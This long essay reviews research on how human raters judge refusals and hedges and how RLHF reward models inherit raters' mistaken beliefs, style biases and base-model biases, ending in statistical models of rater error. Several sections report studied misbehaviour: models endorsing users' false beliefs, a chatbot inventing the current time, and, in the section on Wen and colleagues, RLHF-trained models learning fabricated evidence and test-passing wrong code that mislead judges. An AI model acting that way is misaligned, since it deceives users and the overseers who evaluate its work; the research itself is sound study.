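Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the answers a system did give as about equally accurate whether it never, rarely or often refused. Nor did participants think the system was more confident in those answers when it refused more often. A model that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. Raters who understood this would rate its other answers higher, which could make up for some of the approval it loses by refusing.

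But participants had no reason to see refusals as a sign of good judgement, because in every group half of the answers the system did give were false. The experiment shows that people don't automatically see refusals this way. It didn't test whether they would learn to with a system whose refusals replaced its errors.

Without that credit, refusing lowers the average rating. People who saw two explained refusals rated the 18 replies 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none (p = 0.049). The average would still have fallen by about 0.12 if both refusals had replaced fabricated answers, because people were less satisfied with an explained refusal than with a fabrication.

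### Questions with nothing at stake

The participants had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the answers, and a false belief about swallowing gum would not have harmed them. So f may be close to zero here, or even positive if the answer is entertaining. The same people might well prefer a refusal to a false answer about the dose of a drug they take. The participants also saw prepared replies, so they couldn't rephrase a question after a refusal, as an ordinary user would.

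However, paid raters are in much the same position. A person who compares two replies about a small town's library usually doesn't live there and won't visit the library. So the experiment may be better evidence of how raters label replies for developers than of what users want when they depend on an answer.

Some evidence suggests that stakes affect how much people rely on AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost never said "I don't know". They answered correctly about a third as often as people without access, but were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy and penalised errors, people followed the advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often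 than people without the AI.

This experiment measured whether people admit their own ignorance and did not test how they rate a model that does so. The results still suggest that paying raters for accuracy would make them more careful about what they accept, but would not remove the influence of an answer they have already seen. A rater who reads "It opened in 1911" beside a response that admits not knowing may feel that the question has been settled.

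### Hedges placed at random

A hedge gives an answer but expresses doubt about it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw a fictional search engine's answers, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

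| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Trust in its ability and integrity (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use it (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges helped people answer correctly but made them less willing to use the system. A developer who went by users' approval would therefore remove the wording that helped users most. The hedges did not significantly change people's trust in the system's ability, benevolence or integrity, so their reluctance to use it doesn't seem to come from a lower opinion of it. However, they were less confident in the answers it hedged.

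Random hedges could help only because the system was so often wrong. They made people use its answers less, and in the first-person group people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the system was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the system was right. If those rates held for other systems, random hedging would improve accuracy only for systems that were right less than about 57% of the time.

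Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or trying to seem human. These are beliefs about the system's honesty, and people formed very different ones from the same words. About 21% of the first-person group blamed limitations of the system itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. That may be why only the first-person hedges made people want to use it less.

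### Hedges placed on mistakes

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's hedges depend on whether it is wrong. They used a puzzle in which a human helper sees the target pattern and describes each piece to an AI worker, which sees the available pieces but not the target. They asked 210 people to view recorded exchanges from the helper's side and say whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time.

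| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the AI's original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description helped because it let them compare the piece with what the helper had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves reduced people's acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 36% and barely changed their acceptance of right ones. Their decisions were then about as good as those of participants who could see the board.

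The researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place these hedges. In another group, they used the same wording but placed it according to the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the placement was hardly better than chance. When a hedge fell on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

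Participants in both groups reacted to the hedges, but the hedges helped much more when they marked real errors. Participants judged moves and did not rate the AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a well-placed hedge lowers approval of the AI.

### When a hedge informs the listener

A hedge is informative if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of library dates right, and a user, like Ana, values a right date at 1, a wrong one at −2 and no date at 0. If the chatbot never hedges, her best option is to use every date, which is worth an average of 0.1 per question.

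If the model hedges on 60% of its wrong dates and 10% of its right ones, a hedged date is right only 28% of the time and an unhedged one 84% of the time. If she uses only the unhedged dates, she averages 0.39 per question. But if the model hedges on 30% of its dates regardless of whether they are right, hedged dates are as reliable as the others, and ignoring the hedged dates reduces her average to 0.07.

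Models' hedges contain some information about whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with a key detail missing. Without being prompted to express doubt, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for all answers, so a hedge was a useful warning. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time, only slightly less than the overall rate. A rater who takes the lack of a hedge in "It opened in 1911" as evidence for the date is relying on a weak signal, at least with these models, which ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

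The form of a warning also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, while showing uncertainty about the whole output made them less confident in their own answers. Showing uncertainty about relations within the reply also led people to check less elsewhere, perhaps because they felt the system had already checked for them.

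Even a well-placed hedge can lower a model's ratings. In the library example, the hedge lowers the user's confidence in a date from 70% to 28%, so she will probably rate that reply lower than one that states the same date without it. The hedge helps her avoid a wrong date and gives her more reason to trust unhedged dates, but a rater who scores one reply and never learns the right date sees neither benefit. If developers showed her the right date before she rated the reply, she could reward hedges on wrong answers and mark down hedges on right ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that RLHF can make models overconfident by penalising expressions of uncertainty, which could happen if reward models learn to score hedged text lower.

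But people approve of some ways of admitting that information is missing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, perhaps partly because the assistant tailored its answers to their replies. By asking, the assistant revealed that it lacked information, as it does when it refuses, but people still got an answer. They may therefore dislike refusals more for the missing answer than for the admission.

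But they also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a task requirement. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. If a developer trained on their satisfaction, the assistant would learn to ask more questions, even though the questions had made its mistakes easier to miss.

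## Do reward models inherit raters' mistakes?

The prediction that an assistant trained on user satisfaction would ask too many questions assumes that the reward model learns whatever raised people's ratings, including their mistakes. For a mistake to be inherited this way, a mistaken belief must shift many raters' labels in the same direction, the reward model must fit those labels, and training must push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

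Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so how wide is it?" One reply agrees and gives a width. The other explains that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. If every rater knew this, the correction might win 60% of comparisons, since some people find corrections tiresome. But suppose enough raters think the wall is visible that the correction wins only 45%.

Random error would do much less harm. If raters clicked at random one time in ten, the informed raters' 60% would fall to 59%, and the correction would still be ahead. With the mistaken raters, more labels only narrow the margin of error around 45%. After 100 comparisons, the margin is about 10 points, so the correction could still come out ahead by chance. After 10,000, it is about 1 point, and the reward model will almost certainly rank the two replies in the wrong order.

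### How training enlarges a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study replies that endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit any pattern. They show that if the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices, endorsing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one is above zero.

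Endorsing replies can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward than correcting replies, because a few strong rejections can outweigh a widespread mild bias. Suppose endorsing replies win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.1, so the correcting replies get the higher average reward.

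When the bias does reach the reward model, training can enlarge it. If β is the price of drifting from the starting model π₀, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If every reply that endorses a claim scores Δ higher than every reply that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(Δ / β). Suppose the starting model endorses the claim about the wall 30% of the time, and raters pick the endorsement in 55% of comparisons, which makes Δ about 0.2.

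| β | Endorsements after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

With a low enough β, a 55% majority among raters produces a policy that nearly always endorses the mistaken claim. If the starting model endorsed the claim in one of every thousand replies, training with β = 0.1 would raise that to about seven. A starting model that is reliably accurate about the claim therefore has some protection.

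Real training only approximates this formula. Shapira and colleagues also show that under strong optimisation, a few endorsing replies with very high scores can matter more than the averages.

### Do preference data reward agreement with false beliefs?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

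Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. Matching the user is also not always a mistake, for example when a reply respects their taste in poetry.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and reward models prefer well-written replies that confirm a user's mistaken belief to replies that correct it. Both usually favoured the correction, but not reliably. In another test, the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one that the reward model for Claude 2 scored highest. These replies were less truthful than those chosen when the same reward model scored a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model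 could therefore distinguish truthful replies better than its ordinary scores suggested.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score replies that endorse a user's error above replies that correct it. They took factual questions, including some from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest score, they got more endorsements on those prompts and fewer on the rest, as the theory predicts.

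Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, each only on questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a user's suggestion to each question.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
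| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

These tests show that reward models sometimes favour a user's false belief, which is slightly different from favouring a widely held one. A direct test of the latter would leave out the user's opinion and compare a common misconception with an equally fluent error that hardly anyone believes. If raters' own misconceptions had shaped the scores, the common error should score higher.

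### Pleasing the user or sharing the mistake

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters could favour a reply that endorses a false claim. A rater may know the claim is false but like a supportive reply, which is a matter of values. Or she may believe the claim and think she is rewarding the truth.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters' own beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because anyone who writes a false claim probably believes it. The bias should weaken when independent raters label the same replies. They did not test this. It matters for data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own prompts. However, a person who wrote the prompt may also enjoy being agreed with more than a stranger would, so the comparison would work better if researchers also asked both groups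 whether they believed the claim.

Research on sycophancy rarely collects that information. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that these researchers do not evaluate how people perceive the model's replies. Counting how often a model agrees with users can't show whether its raters were flattered or misinformed.

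### Other sources of the same bias

A reward model can also favour falsehoods for reasons unrelated to what raters believe. Each possible source would leave different evidence.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Raters' mistaken beliefs | Raters change their labels when they learn the facts, and a reward model trained on the new labels loses the bias |
| The pretrained base model | The bias exists before preference training, or differs between reward models that share labels but have different base models |
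| Length and style | The bias disappears when the replies match in length and format |
| Synthetic labels | An AI judge's labels carry the bias, but people's labels on the same pairs do not |

Sycophancy could plausibly come from the base model rather than from raters' mistakes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 versions of open models from five families, from pretraining to release. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence shifted the odds of B. Measuring the shift separates the claim's influence from how firmly the model held its original answer, whereas counting changed answers mixes the two.

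Every base model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Preference labels can't have created this habit, because the models had it before anyone rated them. But when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. Later training therefore does create a form of sycophancy, but preference labels can't be its only cause, because it also appeared in versions that developers had fine-tuned only on example answers.

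These results concern models that write answers, but a reward model is usually built from one and can keep some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

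To rule out differences in the labels, the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The difference persisted, but it shrank as they added comparisons and had mostly disappeared by about 100,000. At that point, models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two. Another team's pair of reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method may preserve more of the base model.

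Developers can partly test where a reward model's bias came from by adding more labels from the same raters. If the bias fades, it probably came from the base model, because more labels would only reinforce a bias the raters shared. If it remains, it could have come from the base model or the raters. The study by Christian and colleagues measured rankings of words rather than factual errors, so it shows that biases can pass from a base model to a reward model but not how many misconceptions do.

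Supervised fine-tuning on example answers can also reduce truthfulness. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after RLHF on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who compared only the original and final models might wrongly attribute the drop to the raters' preferences.

Style also explains some of reward models' mistakes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to correct their bias towards certain formats. Language models aligned with the corrected reward models were more truthful on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. The correction did not change raters' beliefs about the facts, so some of the original falsehoods must have come from the reward for formatting. That reward may reflect a mistaken belief, though,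 if raters take neat lists as a sign that someone checked the content.

A style bias can also reverse. Fein and colleagues found that the older DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated their data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected, so the new bias could have arisen even if no rater believed that short answers are more accurate.

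For synthetic data, Fein and colleagues checked whether reward scores correlate with a reply's similarity to a particular language model's writing. They found correlations that averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4, and suggest that reward models may pick up the style of the models that wrote their training replies. An AI judge can also add its own misconceptions because it learned from human-written text.

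### Hedges in the labels and in the scores

Hedging is a useful case because researchers have measured it in both preference labels and reward models. In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt and found them in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones (e.g. "I'm certain"). Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, so the raters disliked doubt but did not particularly favor certainty.

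Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it differently worded replies to questions about capital cities, and it scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

If we put those averages into the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain wording beats the hedged one 99.7% of the time, far more often than we would expect from the labels. The comparison is rough, because raters saw hedges inside whole texts while the reward model saw short openings such as "I think it's". More than half of the penalty also fell on emphatic wording, so the reward model may partly have penalised any extra words before the answer. The labels and the scores both favour plain wording, but the reward model favours it more strongly than the raters did.

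Developers' own models are consistent with this explanation. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-tuned version expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. The change therefore probably didn't come from the base model.

However, Zhou and colleagues did not show that the raters were mistaken. If hedged answers in the data were wrong more often, as Sadi and colleagues later found for five open models, a rater who couldn't check the facts had a good reason to prefer plain ones. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so some of the labels may not reflect people's judgements.

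In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score replies that differ only in stated confidence. They took replies from RewardBench, a collection of paired replies for testing reward models, and made two copies of each, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair.

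The two copies differed only in a number, so neither length nor content can explain this result. Raters can't have taught the bias directly, because preference datasets generally contain no such scores. The reward models must have generalised from something else, such as the tone of confident replies or a pattern in the pretraining text.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it favours high confidence on replies that raters chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

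reward = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reply's score without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and a reply scores 2, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 2.8, while stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If a reply scores below the average, stating higher confidence lowers its reward.

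Both corrections made the trained models' stated confidence match their accuracy better. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the first correction reduced the average mismatch by 6.44 percentage points for a model based on Llama 3 and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither correction uses an answer key, so they correct a bias about confidence but not the raters' mistaken beliefs about the facts. If raters chose the claim about the Great Wall because they believed it, the first correction teaches the reward model to favour saying it confidently. The second does the same if the claim gets an above-average score.

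### Hedged answers in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the reward model Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, some close to the best available, to see whether the bias persisted in 2026. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They thought a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

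All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. This is more serious than a mild preference for directness, because it rewards a false statement over a true one. The researchers didn't trace the bias to particular labels, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from raters.

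Their correction works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every reply:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

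With α = 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new representation is (0, 4), so the reward model can no longer use the first number.

After the correction, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions they got right and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test, stayed at 70.1%. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining.

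The correction can also remove useful information. In a related test with replies labelled as low, medium or high confidence, the full correction raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the correction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

Fein and colleagues could not use the same technique to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This makes sense if a reward model uses a user's suggestion partly as evidence about the answer, since the same signal then helps when the suggestion is right and misleads when it is wrong.

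### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how the problem affects new human judges, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One learned from the judgements of people who had assessed such arguments without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they simulated raters instead. People in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available.

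Then 35 experienced readers judged the arguments, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. A false positive is a wrong output that a judge accepted.

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
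|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positives before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positives after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

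After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and contained more convincing fabricated evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests people wrote. In one case, the model's program after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test its judge tried, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% and failed the judge's first test. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

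Wen and colleagues' study is the best evidence here about output beliefs, because the judges' values could have little effect on their judgements. The researchers asked whether each output was correct, not which one the judges liked. They also paid more for right judgements, so a judge who accepted a wrong program had a false belief about it.

A comparison run supports the view that the flawed reward was the cause. The researchers trained the same models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, people said they were unsure more often, because this reward did not make the arguments more persuasive. On the programming task, their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

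The experiment doesn't trace each error to a particular label. The programming reward came from simulated raters, and the short time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead. But developers often collect new labels on the latest model's outputs, and if those raters accept more wrong answers than the previous group did, the next reward model will learn from worse labels than the last one did.

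### Capability beliefs

The claim that reward models inherit raters' mistaken beliefs about a model's capabilities rests on inference. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an example of how this might happen. A user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answered, "It is currently 3:47 PM JST." When the user objected that it had no access to real-time data, it apologised and agreed. DeVilling argues that RLHF causes such answers by rewarding fluent confidence over evidence.

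That explanation is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Raters may have preferred definite times because they thought the chatbot had a clock, or only because they disliked refusals. The base model could also have learned the habit of stating a time from text in which people who ask the time usually get an answer.

The driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues supports the first step, from beliefs to labels. It doesn't test the second, because they did not train a reward model on those labels.

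Raters' beliefs about what a model can do may also be harder to correct than their beliefs about the world. A developer can check a claim about the Great Wall against a reference work and fix the label. But whether "3:47 PM" deserves a high score depends on whether the system had a clock when it answered, which, as with the library search, can't be determined from the text of the reply.

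## When raters disagree, do they differ in values or in beliefs?

When raters disagree, a developer knows that something differs between them, whereas a mistake they all share can't be detected from their labels. Raters who disagree may want different things from a reply or believe different things about it. They may also have understood the prompt differently, or one of them may have clicked without reading. A majority vote, the usual way to combine labels, treats all these cases alike.

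### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual labels behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The paper counts raters as diverging on a pair if they preferred different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

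To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column of the table is an interpretation that does not come from the study.

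| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What probably differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Values |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Values |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Values |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Values |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Reading of the task |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Reading of the task, including who is asking |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% | Output beliefs |
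| Capability refusals | 4% | 4% | Capability and honesty beliefs |
| Safety refusals | 16% | 0% | Values, and beliefs about what causes harm |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Values or beliefs |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than raters' errors. That is probably right for pairs like the 356-word and 53-word replies to a user who asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift. But the researchers assigned the causes by reading the texts, so they could not tell whether a rater took length as a sign of care. Some of the disagreement they attributed to style may therefore come from differences in belief.

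Beliefs are easier to see in the capability refusals. One user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One reply said the expression could not be evaluated, and the other offered an interpretation. A rater who works out that the answer is 20 will think the refusal is false, while a rater who sees only gibberish may think it is honest. Such pairs make up roughly 1 to 2% of all pairs in either dataset. Beliefs about capability could affect more ratings than this, because raters who all mark down a refusal for the same mistaken reason don't disagree with each other.

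The error category could also hide a difference in values, if two raters spot the same mistake and only one of them minds. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that a person's judgement of whether a reply is correct almost perfectly matches her judgement of its overall quality. So raters who split over an error probably disagree about whether it is there. (The match could also arise the other way round, if people decide that the replies they like are correct.)

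### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every label records a preference, and they distinguish four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion, and a constructed preference is an opinion made up on the spot. A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example from confusing instructions. A genuine preference reflects something the rater values, though it may not be fully settled. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, change how they elicit constructed preferences, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and train without reservation only on genuine preferences.

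To tell the types apart, they check whether a rater gives the same answer to the same item at another time, to the same content in other words, to the same pair in reverse order, and to different items that involve the same value.

In PRISM, one of their two datasets, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the exchange of "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. The sample includes only large inconsistencies, so it can't show what share of all labels are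 genuine.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference. But if the rater didn't know how reactors work, she could have mistaken the rewording for an ordinary engineering question. In that case, her dislike of dangerous requests was stable, and her ratings differed because she falsely believed the second request was harmless.

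Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm. The remaining raters saw more harm, and less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm rating). The filter itself could explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely differ from herself by 15 points, so the filter favours people who find most prompts harmful over people who draw distinctions. The flipped verdicts show that the results depend heavily on which raters are kept, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

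They also point out that consistency tests cannot detect when one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "supportive". The tests also miss settled false beliefs, because a rater who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will still think so next week.

### One hidden truth and several fallible raters

Statisticians have tried to separate good labels from bad ones since long before RLHF. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each person who compiles a patient's record gets something wrong when nobody has the true answer to compare it with. Their model assumes that every item has one true category. Each rater has her own table of error rates, which gives the chance that she will choose each label for each true category. If item i has true category k with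 a prior probability π(k), then after seeing the labels

P(truth is k | labels) ∝ π(k) × the product, over raters, of P(her label | truth is k)

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with three raters and two categories. We can read the categories as "correct" and "wrong" and suppose that 20% of replies are correct.

| | Says "correct" of a correct reply | Says "correct" of a wrong reply | Her label here |
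|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 75% | 40% | Correct |
| Second rater | 65% | 30% | Correct |
| Third rater | 90% | 20% | Wrong |

If the reply is correct, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it is wrong, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The chance that it is correct is therefore only 11%, although two of the three raters said it was. The chance is low partly because of the assumption that most replies are wrong, but even with equal starting odds it would be 34%.

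Nobody knows the error rates beforehand. The EM algorithm begins with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. A rater's labels get more weight when she agrees with others who also seem reliable. If she says "correct" 90% of the time regardless of the true category, her labels carry no information about it and don't affect the estimated categories.

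*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with GLAD, which replaces the table of error rates with one ability score per rater and adds a difficulty score for each item. GLAD can account for questions that are hard for everyone, but it can't represent a rater who errs mostly in one direction.

Dawid and Skene's model treats raters' mistakes as independent once the truth is fixed, so two raters who learned the same myth at school count as two separate pieces of evidence for it. Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many raters always give the wrong answer, the model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. Swapping the true categories and changing every rater's error rates to match fits the labels equally well. To choose between the two versions, we have to assume that raters are usually right, just as we had to make an assumption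 about rationality to rule out the rater who always acts against her own wishes.

### Effort, noise and golden questions

The idea of one true label suits a date better than a choice between two poems. Newer models therefore drop it and estimate how much attention a rater pays. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater considers a pair carefully with probability η, her commitment, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of careful people would pick reply A, she picks it with probability

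η · p + (1 − η) / 2

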